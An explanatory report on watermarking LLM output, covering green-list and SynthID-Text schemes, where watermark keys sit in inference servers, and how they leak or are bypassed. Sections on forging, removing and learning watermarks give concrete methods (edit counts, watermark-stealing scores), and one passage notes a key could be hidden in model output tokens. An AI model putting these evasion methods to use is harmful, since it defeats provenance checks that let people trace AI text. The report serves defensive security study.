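# How watermark keys can leak or be bypassed inside AI inference systems, and how to protect them

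## What is a watermark key, and where is it while a model writes?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a large language model's output that lets a computer test later whether the model wrote a given passage. The pattern lies in which words the model chose where several would have worked. Readers don't notice it, and the provider adds no hidden characters. The pattern is determined by a secret number or short list of numbers called the watermark key. The software that runs the model needs the key each time it produces a word.

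Providers now run such watermarks on a large scale. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way. The European Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed the voluntary code of practice on marking by the end of July. Google marks text from its Gemini chatbot, and Anthropic marks text from Claude. Few incidents involving watermark keys are public, so much of the evidence on how a key could leak comes from other secrets on the same kinds of servers, such as passwords and cloud credentials.

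### The green-list scheme

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Watermarking schemes change either the scores or the random draw.

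The best-known scheme is the green list, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) gives its steps in order:

1. The software takes the last few tokens and hashes them together with the key. A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. That number becomes the seed of a pseudorandom number generator (PRNG), code that turns a seed into a reproducible stream of random-looking numbers.
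3. With those numbers the software splits the vocabulary in two. A fraction γ of the tokens forms the green list and the rest forms the red list.
4. The software adds a fixed amount δ to the logit of every green token, applies softmax and samples as usual.

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up to the original proposal, describes the scheme by four parameters: the hash function, the number of preceding tokens it takes as input, γ and δ. These settings and the key make up the watermark configuration, which is all that is needed to apply or detect the watermark.

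Adding δ to a token's logit multiplies that token's weight by e^δ before softmax converts the weights to probabilities that sum to one. At δ = 2, the factor is about 7.4. If the model is choosing between a green word and a red word that it finds equally likely, the green word's chance rises from 50% to 88%. If the red word starts with 99.9% of the probability, the green word's chance rises only from 0.1% to about 0.7%. The watermark therefore leaves little trace in passages where only one word is right.

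A detector needs the text and the configuration but has no need of the model. At each position it repeats steps 1 to 3 and checks whether the token that stands there is green. Text written without the key falls on the green list a fraction γ of the time, by chance. If g of T tokens are green, the z-score gives the distance from chance in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With T = 200 and γ = 0.25, chance would give an average of 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.12. A passage with 90 green tokens has z = 40/6.12, or about 6.5. If tokens were independent draws, unmarked text would reach that count less than once in a billion passages. Length matters because 9 green tokens out of 20 are the same 45% share but give a z of only 2.1. A detector with the wrong key would find about 50 green tokens in the 200-token passage and report no mark.

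Ceppi and Sanchez (2026) measured these scores in *Flip, Don't Shuffle*. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, to continue 500 snippets of web text by up to 200 tokens each. At γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the green-list scheme reached a mean z of 6.9, close to the worked example. The mean fell to 3.2 at δ = 1 and rose to 15.5 at δ = 5, but text quality dropped at δ = 5. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a second model predicts the text, rose by 6.9 from a baseline of about 5.4.

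Real text does not quite behave like independent draws. Ceppi and Sanchez tested a variant that also hashes the candidate token and found that unmarked text scored about −0.5 on average at γ = 0.25, where theory predicts 0. Operators leave a margin for such departures. The sample detector in the documentation of *vllm-sbw*, a software package that implements Ceppi and Sanchez's own version of the green list, uses a threshold of 4. For 200 tokens at γ = 0.25, this means at least 75 must be green.

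### SynthID-Text, the deployed case

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text is the watermarking scheme with the largest documented deployment. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) compared user ratings of nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses from live traffic. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Google then put the watermark into production. Claude's watermark is a version of the same method, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026).

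The software computes the seed much as the green-list scheme does, by hashing the last four tokens together with the key. From the seed it derives a set of functions, g₁, g₂ and so on, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. It then chooses the next token by a knockout tournament. With three layers, the software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, possibly with repeats, and pairs them at random. In each pair the candidate with the higher g₁ value goes through, and a coin toss settles ties. The software then compares the four winners in pairs using g₂, and the last two using g₃. To detect the mark, a detector averages the g-values over all tokens and layers of a passage. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

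Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 layers. A literal tournament of that depth would need 2³⁰ candidates, over a billion, for each token, but arithmetic on the probabilities gives the same result. Let q be the total probability of all tokens whose value is 1 in a given layer. A token with value 1 beats every opponent with value 0 and wins half its ties, so its probability is multiplied by 2 − q. A token with value 0 can win only ties, so its probability is multiplied by 1 − q. Two equally likely tokens with values 1 and 0 thus move from 50:50 to 75:25 in one layer. Ceppi and Sanchez describe the running code as 30 reweighting passes in sequence. The multiplier averages exactly 1 over random seeds, because a token has value 1 half the time and q averages one half. This form of the scheme therefore leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged on average, whereas the green list distorts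 them. Anyone who knows the key can predict the seeds and easily compute the bias at each step.

In the public version of SynthID Text, the secret is a short list of integers. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) announced that the scheme had been added to Transformers, the company's widely used library for running models, and explained the two required settings. The `keys setting` is the list itself, with a recommended length of 20 to 30 unique, randomly generated integers. Each integer feeds the g-function for one layer. The second setting, `ngram_len`, has a suggested value of 5, which covers the four context tokens and the token under consideration. A larger value makes the watermark easier to detect but also easier to break by editing. Thirty integers of eight bytes each take up 240 bytes, about as much as a line or two of text.

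Hugging Face advises giving each model its own configuration, "stored securely and privately, otherwise your watermark may be replicable by others." In the same announcement, it says that models with the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) can share a configuration and a detector. Sharing saves work, since each configuration needs a detector trained on a recommended minimum of 10,000 examples. But it also puts the same secret in more places, and a single leak compromises the watermark of every model that shares it.

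Image and audio watermarks often have no such list of numbers. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one trained neural network writes the mark into a finished picture and another reads it, so an attacker may want the networks themselves. The paper lists model stealing and secret extraction among the threats and extends its threat-modeling conclusions to audio.

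### From the secret store to the GPU

An operator who follows ordinary practice keeps the watermark key in a secret store, a service that encrypts passwords and similar values and releases them to approved programs. The sampling step needs the key unencrypted, so deployment software fetches it and places it in plain form in a configuration object, a data structure that also holds the other settings. In Transformers, this object is called `SynthIDTextWatermarkingConfig`, and the calling program passes it to the function that generates text.

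From there the key enters the process of the inference server, the software that loads a model and answers requests, such as vLLM, Triton or Ollama. The server usually uses the key in a logits processor, code that changes the model's scores just before sampling. Google says SynthID Text is, in practice, a logits processor. vLLM's *Logits Processors* explains that the server gives this code a table of raw scores, with one row per request and one column per vocabulary token, and the processor adjusts the rows of the requests that use it. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* says vLLM loads a custom processor when the engine starts, creates it once and calls it for every batch. A key stored in that processor stays in memory until the server shuts down.

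The server also uses the key very often. Dathathri and colleagues timed Gemma 7B, a small Google model, at 15.6 milliseconds per token with the watermark on. At that speed, a single stream of text uses the key about 64 times a second, and a busy server handles many streams at once. The key is in constant use while the model writes, so it can't be locked away between uses as a secret needed once a day could be.

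Some operators have to supply the processor themselves. Ceppi and Sanchez noted in September 2026 that no SynthID processor compatible with vLLM existed. NVIDIA's *Custom Logits Processing* explains how to add a custom processor to the company's packaged model servers. The operator writes a script, places it in a local directory and mounts that directory into the container, the isolated environment in which the server runs. The code that handles the key is then an ordinary file on the host machine, and anyone who can write to the directory can change what the server runs when it next starts.

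Depending on the scheme, the key may also reach the graphics processor (GPU). The original green-list code uses the main processor to help shuffle the vocabulary. Ceppi and Sanchez moved the whole computation into a single GPU program to save time, so the key or the seeds computed from it must be in GPU memory. Large models run across several GPUs, and Ceppi and Sanchez point out that each device could compute identical green lists "from the shared key". They have not tested that arrangement, but it would put a copy of the key on every device.

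In *vllm-sbw*, by contrast, the caller sends the key with each request as a parameter named `hash_key`, according to its documentation. The key therefore passes through the client program and any gateway in front of the server before it reaches the process that needs it.

The table lists who or what can access the key at each stage. It is based on how such software is built, and no public incident report traces a watermark key through all the stages.

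| Stop | Form of the key | Who or what can touch it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret store | Encrypted at rest | The store's administrators; every account or program with permission to read the entry |
| Configuration object | Plain numbers beside the other settings | Deployment scripts and the staff who maintain them; any code that prints or saves the object |
| Server process | Plain numbers in main memory | All code loaded into the process, including third-party packages; the machine's administrator; containers with administrator-like rights on the same machine |
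| Logits processor | A value that the code reads at every step | Whoever can edit or replace the processor's file; clients, if the server accepts watermark settings in requests |
| GPU | The key or seeds computed from it | The GPU program and driver; the machine's administrator; other software with access to the same device memory |

The key's route can also extend beyond the provider's own machines. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for most Claude models when accessed through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. When a partner's hardware runs the model, sampling also happens on that hardware, so the key or something computed from it must be available there.

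### One secret for marking and detecting

The usual schemes are symmetric, meaning that anyone who can detect the watermark also has the key needed to make it. To check whether a token is green, the detector must repeat the hash with the same key to rebuild the green list for that position. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes detection as replaying the hashing token by token, using the secret key and the preceding tokens. A program that can rebuild the list can also watermark text by raising the scores of the tokens on it.

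In the general framework of *Mark My Words* (2023), the marking and verification procedures both take the key as a parameter. Hugging Face's *Generation features* likewise requires the green-list detector to have the same configuration as the generator. *Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how detection uses the key in SynthID-Text. The researchers rewrote datasets with watermarked text, using a different key for each, so that owners could later check whether someone had trained a model on them. By testing a suspect model's output against each key in turn, they could tell which dataset its makers had used. If two owners had shared a key, the test could not have told their datasets apart, and an owner who published a key to prove a case would have allowed anyone to produce the same mark.

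So a key can also leak wherever someone runs a detector. A provider that gave newspapers and regulators a detector to run on their own computers would also let them mark text as the provider's. Anthropic instead offers detection as an online service, in private preview as of December 2026, to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers and some businesses. These users submit text and receive a verdict, so the key can stay with the provider. Common schemes use the same key to mark and detect text, but *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, by Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, presents a scheme whose detector contains no secret.

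### Disclosure and bypass

A watermark can fail inside the server in two ways. In disclosure, someone learns the key. In bypass, the server produces text without a sound watermark, though the key stays secret.

The *vllm-sbw* documentation illustrates both disclosure and bypass. The default value of `hash_key` is 15485863, the same number that Ceppi and Sanchez report using in their experiments. If an operator never changes it, the watermark's key is public from the start, and nobody has to steal it. According to the documentation, a request with `delta` set to 0.0 returns unmarked text. If outside customers can set that parameter, any of them can turn off the watermark without knowing the key.

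A watermark can be bypassed by accident. Anthropic warns that six older Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the text watermark when a customer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k settings, which control how freely the server samples. Developers change these settings for ordinary reasons. Defaults can also leave text without a watermark. The sample custom processor that vLLM publishes is off unless a request includes an argument to turn it on, and the server can skip the step when no request in the batch includes it. If a watermark were built this way, text would go unmarked whenever the sender forgot the argument.

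Disclosure and bypass look different from outside. After a disclosure, the server still marks text correctly and the detector still finds the mark, so the output shows no sign of trouble, but outsiders can now forge text that carries the provider's mark. After a bypass, the detector returns a z-score near zero, as it would for text by a human author. Neither term covers removal, where a user rewrites marked text after it has left the server. Ceppi and Sanchez also found that paraphrasing with a small language model lowered the green-list scheme's mean z-score from about 6 to about 1, although the server had marked the text correctly and the key was safe.

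Key leaks and watermark bypasses also need different defenses. Encrypting the key in a secret store doesn't stop a customer from turning off the watermark by sending a `delta` of zero. The server can block that parameter, but an administrator could still copy the key from its memory. Someone who can edit the logits processor doesn't need either method, because they can change the same file to write the key to disk or to remove the line that adds δ.

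## What can be done with a leaked key, and does replacing it help?

Someone who learns a provider's watermark key can forge the watermark on any text, remove it from genuine output with a few edits, and privately test texts for it. Evidence on the effects of key theft comes from calculations and laboratory attacks on open models. Several of those attacks forge or remove a watermark without the key, and comparing them with attacks that use the key shows how much stealing it would help an attacker.

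### Forging, removing and detecting with the key

A forger who has the key can run any language model with the provider's watermark configuration. The code for the green list and for SynthID-Text is public. The forger also needs the provider's tokenizer, because the lists refer to tokens by number. The forger's model doesn't need the provider's safety training, so it can produce watermarked text that the provider's own model would refuse to write.

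Reaching a convincing z-score takes little effort. Suppose that n words would fit equally well at each step, and the forger picks a green one whenever there is one. Each word is green with probability γ, so the share of green tokens in the finished text will be about

p = 1 − (1 − γ)ⁿ

With γ = 0.25 and two acceptable words at each step, p is 0.4375. A passage of 200 tokens would then have about 87 or 88 green ones and a z of about 6.1, well above the threshold of 4 in the *vllm-sbw* sample detector. The length needed to reach a chosen z is

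T = z²γ(1 − γ) / (p − γ)²

For z = 4, this gives 86 tokens, or a short paragraph. If only half the positions offer a choice of two words, p falls to about 0.34 and the forger needs 342 tokens. All-green text would reach z = 4 after six tokens, but few useful sentences are entirely green. A careful forger would also avoid scoring too high. At 200 tokens, all-green text has a z of 24.5, while Ceppi and Sanchez measured a mean of 6.9 for genuine output at δ = 2. With the key, the forger can check the score after every word and keep it near 7.

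A key holder can also remove a watermark, because they can see which tokens are green and swap them for red ones. If a genuine watermarked passage of 200 tokens has 90 green ones, its z is 6.5, and swapping 16 of them lowers z to 3.9, just under the threshold. Fewer edits are needed if the scheme hashes the last four tokens, because each swap also changes the green lists at the next four positions. About 45% of the tokens there were green before the swap, and only about 25% will be green by chance afterward, so each edit removes a further 0.8 green tokens on average. Nine well-spaced edits, less than 5% of the passage, should then be enough. Someone without the key can't tell which tokens are green and has to rewrite far more.

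A thief can also use the key to check text for the watermark privately. This lets them test any number of drafts unseen, without going through the provider's detection service, where the provider can count and limit queries. They could also check leaked emails, student essays or news articles to learn who had used the provider's model.

*Blind PRNG Hijacking* (2026) describes another use of the key inside a compromised server. The attacker promotes chosen words only at steps where they are green, so that the surplus of these words looks like a stronger watermark.

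### Learning the watermark from outputs

An attacker who studies enough marked text can also imitate a watermark without finding the key. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) describes the first automated attack of this kind, which works by estimating the green lists. Its main target was a green-list variant that hashes three preceding tokens and the candidate token. Earlier work had considered this variant safe from forging.

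The attacker sends 30,000 prompts to the watermarked model and counts how often each token follows each context in the answers. An ordinary model without a watermark supplies the same counts for comparison. Dividing the first frequency by the second gives a ratio r, and from it a score:

s = min(r, 2) / 2 if r ≥ 1, and s = 0 otherwise

If a token follows a context 3% of the time in marked text and 2% in ordinary text, the ratio r is 1.5 and the score s is 0.75, which suggests that the token is green after that context. An attacker can forge the watermark by adding an amount proportional to s to the token's logit in another model, or remove it from a text by subtracting that amount in a paraphrasing model.

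The main difficulty is a lack of data, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows a trillion different three-token contexts and most never occur in the sample. The attack therefore also uses counts for single context tokens, which are much more common. With this step, more than 80% of the forgeries passed as watermarked on a detector set to flag one unmarked text in 1,000 and also received a good quality rating from GPT-4. Without it, average success fell below 50%. The queries cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices. The stolen estimates also helped a standard paraphrasing program remove the mark from long texts, raising its success rate from almost 0% to over 80%.

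SynthID-Text proved much harder to forge. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) of ETH Zurich ran the same attack on a Llama model carrying Google's watermark, and only 4% of forgeries succeeded with 30,000 queries. To find out why, they added SynthID-Text's features one at a time to a green-list scheme. Lengthening the hashed context cut success from over 80% to 15%, then tournament sampling cut it to 9%, and finally a cache that leaves repeated contexts unmarked cut it to 4%.

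With 90,000 queries, which would cost about $126 at 2024 prices, the forger's success rate rose back to 15%. A detector trained on the provider's own model reduced it to 5%, because the forger's text came from a different model. But the longer context makes the watermark fragile, and the paraphrasing program alone removed SynthID-Text from over 90% of texts.

Attacks published in 2026 show the same pattern. In *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) assumed the attacker doesn't know which context tokens the watermark uses. Their program makes a separate estimate for every possible subset of the context tokens and picks the most useful one at each step. After it processed 10,000 marked texts, detectors with a 1% false-positive rate accepted 36% to 48% of its green-list forgeries but 4% to 13% of its SynthID-Text forgeries. When the program guided a paraphraser instead, the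 detectors did little better than guessing.

In *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026) let the attacker read a scheme's published design and choose between forging the watermark and removing it. The attacker forged SynthID-Text in 6% of attempts on a small model, while paraphrasing erased 66% of its signal. Real attackers can make the same choice because, as the researchers note, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have explained their methods.

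Results for the green list vary much more. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two forging methods under the same rules. Detectors accepted 98% to 100% of the forgeries made with DE-MARK, and 47% to 64% of the forgeries also passed an automatic quality check. DE-MARK needs live access to the model and its token probabilities. The 2024 ETH Zurich method, which needs only output text, succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, compared with more than 80% in the original tests.

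One likely reason for the gap is watermark strength, since a stronger watermark is easier both to detect and to learn. Li and colleagues used δ = 2, which multiplies a green token's weight by about 7. *Mitigating Watermark Stealing Attacks in Generative Models via Multi-Key Watermarking* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) follows the original settings and lists δ = 4, which multiplies the weight by about 55.

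An attacker can estimate the key itself in schemes that use a secret sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 directly in the random draw. *Toward Breaking Watermarks in Distortion-free Large Language Models* (Reynolds, Obitayo and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on text simplified to two symbols, 0 and 1. The model writes a 1 at a given position if the secret number there is greater than the probability of a 0. If the model writes a 1 when that probability is 0.3, and a 0 at the same position when it is 0.5, the secret number must lie between 0.3 and 0.5. More samples narrow the range. The attack worked on a very small model, but the researchers haven't yet extended it to a full vocabulary. It also doesn't carry over directly to the green list or SynthID-Text, which pass the key through a hash function before it affects the output.

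Some forgeries need neither a key nor an estimate. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to make watermarked text false by changing fewer than three words. In 94% of cases, the altered text still scored above 4. Any watermark that survives light editing has this weakness. However, the attacker must start from text that the provider's model will generate, and can change only a little of it.

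Some watermarks also carry a message, typically the identifier of the account that requested the text. In *Pin It on Anyone*, Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026) made the decoder name a different user. Their attacker compares the token probabilities of a few accounts with those of the unmarked model to find each account's green list, the tokens whose probabilities the watermark raises. Two accounts have different lists at a step only if their identifiers differ in the bit that the step encodes. By comparing lists, the attacker can work out which tokens the watermark would favor for another person's identifier, then use a paraphrasing model to rewrite the text with those tokens.

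For one such scheme, the decoder returned exactly the chosen identifier in 96% to 100% of texts. The rewrites were less faithful to the originals than ordinary paraphrases were. The attack also requires the unmarked model and its full token probabilities. Outsiders don't have these for closed models, so Batorski and colleagues describe the attack on such models as an insider threat.

### What theft adds

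For the watermarks that providers use, a stolen key matters mainly because it allows forgery. Published attacks on SynthID-Text forged it in 4% to 15% of attempts, depending on the method and the detector. A thief with the key can keep writing until the detection score is high enough, and should succeed almost every time if the text is long enough and offers some choice of words. The key gives exact values even for contexts that never appeared in any sample. Forging with the key is the same computation as marking, though researchers have not published a test with a stolen production key.

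A stolen key is less useful for removing a watermark, because anyone with a chatbot can ask it to rewrite the text. Li and colleagues found that rewriting a passage with a language model removed the SynthID-Text watermark in 81% to 97% of cases on one standard dataset, and most of the rewrites passed the quality check. The key mainly helps an attacker who wants to preserve the wording, as in a contract or a poem, where changing nine words is better than rewriting the whole text.

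An attacker who steals the key also leaves fewer traces than one who estimates the watermark from queries. Tens of thousands of similar queries can alert a provider, and Pang and colleagues recommend limiting query rates for this reason. Estimation errors also leave artifacts in the forged text. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) found such artifacts in the output of every current method that learns to forge from samples, and built statistical tests to detect them. The ETH Zurich researchers also found them in their SynthID-Text forgeries. An attacker with the correct key makes no estimation errors, so these tests would probably fail.

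### Small keys and public keys

A watermark key is tiny compared with the other secret on an inference server, the model's weights. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An operator can slow their theft by limiting how much data may leave the server. At one gigabyte a day, copying the weights would take 16 days, which gives the operator time to notice.

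The same limit does not protect a SynthID-Text key, whose 240 bytes fit in a single network packet, a line of a log file or a photograph of a screen. The key could even be hidden in the model's ordinary output. A token from a vocabulary of about 152,000 can encode up to about 17.2 bits, so 112 tokens could in principle carry the whole key. No limit that lets the server send normal answers can block a message of that size, so the operator has to prevent unauthorized programs and people from reading the key.

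The public default key in *vllm-sbw*, 15485863, comes from the reference code for the original green-list scheme. According to the README on Ecosyste.ms' *jwkirchenbauer/lm-watermarking* page, it is the millionth prime number, and the developers advise against reusing it in a deployed system. The warning is easy to miss because the README recommends a setting called `selfhash`, shorthand for a longer string that ends in 15485863. An operator who types the short name gets the public key without seeing the number. Anyone can then run the reference detector on the service's output, and a high z-score would confirm that the operator kept the default.

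An operator who copies a sample key from documentation runs the same risk, because other people have that key too. The sample SynthID-Text configuration in Hugging Face's announcement, for example, begins with the integers 654, 400 and 836, although the accompanying instructions are to use randomly generated numbers.

Replacing the default with another short number isn't enough either. An attacker who knows the scheme can test all 90 million eight-digit numbers against one marked passage. If the correct key gives a z-score of 6.5, the chance that at least one wrong key scores as high is about 0.4%, so the attacker could identify the correct one. A random 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible values, far too many to try.

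### Replacing the key

After a leak, a provider can generate a new key and load it on every server. But text generated before the change still carries the old mark, and the provider can't re-mark copies that are already on websites or in people's files. If the detector keeps the old key, the thief can go on forging text that passes. Deleting the old key from the detector stops those forgeries from passing, but the detector then can't recognize any genuine text from before the change.

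The detector can't distinguish old genuine text from new forgeries, because a z-score doesn't show when the text was generated. Embedding a date in the watermark wouldn't solve this, since anyone with the key could embed any date.

Replacing a leaked key protects new text. The thief can't tell which of its tokens are green, and so can no longer remove the watermark precisely or detect it privately. Replacement also limits what a forger can plausibly claim, because a watermark from the old key on a text about events after the change suggests a forgery, provided that all servers had switched by then. If an archive shows that a text existed before the leak, its old watermark is still good evidence that the model generated it. A detector should therefore report which key matched, so that people can give less weight to a compromised one. This requires knowing when the key leaked, which a provider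 may not know because a leak leaves no sign in the output.

A provider could also change keys on a schedule, say every month, so that each theft exposes only a month of text. The detector must then try every key on every passage, and each try is another chance of a false alarm. For a total false-positive rate of α over K independent keys, the rate for each key must be

1 − (1 − α)^(1/K)

Aremu and colleagues use this rule, known as the Šidák correction. For small α, it gives almost exactly α/K. The table shows the effect for a total rate of one in a million, using the normal approximation and γ = 0.25.

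| Keys in the detector | False-positive rate per key | z threshold | Green tokens needed out of 200 | Length needed if 45% of tokens are green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 4.75 | 80 | 106 tokens |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 5.20 | 82 | 127 tokens |
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 5.61 | 85 | 148 tokens |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 6.00 | 87 | 169 tokens |

A hundred keys would cover more than eight years of monthly changes. To keep false alarms at about one per million human texts, the operator would have to raise the threshold from about 4.75 to 5.6, and a typical passage would have to be about 40% longer to reach it. At the old threshold, about 100 of every million human texts would trigger an alarm. The statistical effect of rotation is thus modest, but the practical burden can be greater because the detector does 100 times the work. Training SynthID-Text detectors for 100 configurations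 would also take a million examples at the recommended minimum.

Recovering from a stolen key is easier with digital signatures than with watermarks. A signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, so people can verify a signature without being able to make one. After a theft, the signer can revoke the stolen key by publishing a notice that verifiers check. If an independent service has time-stamped each signature, verifiers can reject those made after the theft and still accept earlier ones. The usual text watermarks have no equivalent of the public key or the time stamp. However, Pang and colleagues point out that a single edit invalidates a signature, so signatures suit files that people pass on unchanged, while watermarks can survive some copying and editing.

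### Using several keys at once

Some researchers propose keeping several keys active and having the server pick one at random for each request. An attacker's sample of outputs then mixes several sets of green lists, which makes the watermark harder to learn. Pang and colleagues tested this on the green-list watermark with an attacker who had collected 2.2 million tokens. Forging succeeded in 91% of attempts against one key, 13% against three keys and almost none against more than seven. The 2024 ETH Zurich team reported that its attack still worked against multiple keys, but it used a larger sample of up to 24 million tokens. Pang and colleagues say they deliberately assumed an attacker with fewer queries.

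More keys also make the watermark easier to remove. Suppose the model finds two words equally likely. With δ = 2, the first word has an 88% chance under a key that makes only it green, and a 12% chance under a key that makes only the second word green. An attacker who asks for the same next word many times sees the average across keys, 50%, which is the unmarked probability. Drawing each word from these averages produces good text without a watermark. Pang and colleagues found that this worked in 36% of attempts against three keys and in more than 97% against more than seven. They found no number of keys that stopped both attacks.

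Aremu and colleagues added a stricter detector that accepts a text only if exactly one key matches, and treats a match with several keys as a sign of forgery. This catches forgers who learned from samples made with a mix of keys, because their texts tend to score higher on all the keys together. With four keys, the success rate of forgeries fell from 56–80% to 15–26%, depending on the scheme and the test prompts. The defense was weaker against an attacker who had samples labelled by key. With 5,000 labelled texts per key, the attacker could sort other outputs by key, learn the pattern of a single key and succeed in 65% of attempts.

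None of this stops a forger who has stolen a key. Aremu and colleagues assume that the provider stores its keys securely, and text forged with a single stolen key matches exactly one key, as the detector requires. If four keys are on the same server, a thief who copies its memory gets all four. Separate keys limit the damage only if the provider keeps them on separate systems, for example one for each product or region. A thief who breaks into one system can then forge only that system's watermark, and the provider has only one key to replace.

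## Who can read the key from a running server?

An inference server needs the unencrypted watermark key for every token it generates, so anyone who can read its memory during generation can read the key. This could be a stranger exploiting a bug over the internet or an engineer with permission to log in. No public report describes someone taking a watermark key this way, so the evidence here is indirect and concerns prompts, passwords and other data in the memory of similar servers.

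### Where copies collect

A server usually has several copies of the key. Most inference software uses Python, and a Python program typically reads the key as text, then converts it to integers. The program can discard the text and integers but has no normal way to overwrite them, so they stay in memory until something else takes the space. If the watermark runs on the GPU, the program also copies the key into a tensor, an array of numbers in GPU memory. Large models often run with one worker process per GPU, and every worker that applies the watermark needs the key. Eight workers would have at least eight copies in main memory and could have eight more on the GPUs.

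Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested whether prompts stay in a serving program's memory after the model has answered. They put a random identifier into each prompt and searched the memory for it once the answer was finished. They recovered prompts because the software had made several copies while processing the request, and the memory allocated for those copies still held the text. Wiping memory removed some of the copies but not all, and copies stayed in main memory even when the GPU did the computing. The test assumes an attacker who has no administrator rights but can run a program under the same user account as the server. A watermark key should be easier to find than an old prompt, because the server keeps it in use until it shuts down.

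A thief who copies a server's memory still has to find the key, because nothing in the copy identifies which number it is. A 64-bit key stored in a tensor takes up eight bytes, and programs normally store such numbers at multiples of eight bytes, so the key could be in any of 125 million places in one gigabyte of memory. The thief can test the number at each place on a marked passage, just as an attacker can test every eight-digit key, and a wrong number is very unlikely to score as high as the correct one. The search takes a lot of computing, but the thief can do it on their own machine.

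Operating systems can also copy the key to disk, because when memory runs short they move data that programs haven't used recently to an area called swap. The copy of the key that the logits processor reads dozens of times a second will probably stay in memory, but text left over from startup may go to disk, where it can survive a restart. Operators can turn swap off, or have the program lock the memory that holds the key so the system doesn't swap it out.

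A crash dump is a copy of a crashed program's memory that the system saves to a file so that engineers can find the fault. A full dump of an inference server would include the copies of the key in main memory. Engineers may then move the file, and the key with it, to less protected places, such as a laptop or a software vendor's systems.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes the Storm-0558 attack on Microsoft's Outlook email service, in which intruders used a stolen signing key to create fake login tokens and enter the accounts of dozens of organizations. Microsoft suggested in September 2023 that the key had left its production network in a crash dump, but added in March 2024 that it had not found a dump containing the key. This explanation is unproven, but it shows that a large operator takes the risk of such leaks seriously. Operators can turn off crash dumps on machines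 that have the watermark key or exclude the key's part of memory from them. Otherwise, they have to guard every dump as carefully as the key.

### A remote user: the Ollama leak

Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes a flaw the security company found in Ollama (CVE-2026-7482). It let people without an account read parts of a server's memory over the internet with three requests. Ollama lets users upload a model file and convert the weights to a different numerical precision. The file's header gives the dimensions of each block of weights, and Ollama multiplied them to work out how many values to read, without checking that the file contained that many. If the number was too high, Ollama read past the end of the file's data into other parts of its memory and saved the result in the new model. The attacker could then have Ollama send that model to an outside server.

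Programmers call this kind of flaw an over-read. Ollama's developers wrote the affected code in Go, a language that normally stops a program from reading past the end of a buffer. According to Cyera, the flaw was in a place where the developers had switched off this protection for low-level memory operations.

The leaked memory contained users' prompts, the standing instructions that operators give their models, and environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts and often include passwords and API keys. In Cyera's demonstration, the header specified a million values. At two bytes per value, one attempt could return up to about 2 megabytes, enough to hold more than 8,000 SynthID-Text keys.

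Estimates of how many servers were exposed differ widely. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 were reachable from the internet. Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 in a passive snapshot on 4 July 2026, two months after the disclosure. Some operators may have closed their servers by then, and the two counts may also rest on different methods. Neither count measures how many servers ran a vulnerable version.

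The sources also disagree about whether Ollama accepts outside connections by default. Cyera reports that it accepts connections from any network when it starts. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482*, the Linux vendor's assessment of the flaw, describes default installations as open only to programs on the same machine. The default may depend on the type of installation, since The Hacker News reports that the Windows desktop version listens only on the machine's internal address. Whatever the default, an operator who wants to serve other people has to open the server to a network, and Ollama has no built-in login to protect it.

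OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, covers all Ollama versions before 0.17.1. The fix compares the number of values with the amount of data before the conversion starts. Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February, and Ollama shared a proposed fix on 25 February, but the public record appeared only in early May. Before then, Cyera warned that users wouldn't know how urgent the update was unless Ollama labeled it as a security fix.

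Whether the attacker could have read a watermark key depends on where the operator put it. Environment variables were among the kinds of data that leaked, so a key stored in one could have leaked. A key elsewhere in the same process could have leaked too, if it was in the stretch of memory that Ollama read. But an over-read can't cross into another process, so if a separate worker process did the sampling and only that worker had ever received the key, the attacker would not have obtained it. Supplying the key as an environment variable usually removes this protection, because the worker inherits the variable from the program that starts it, and that program then holds the key too.

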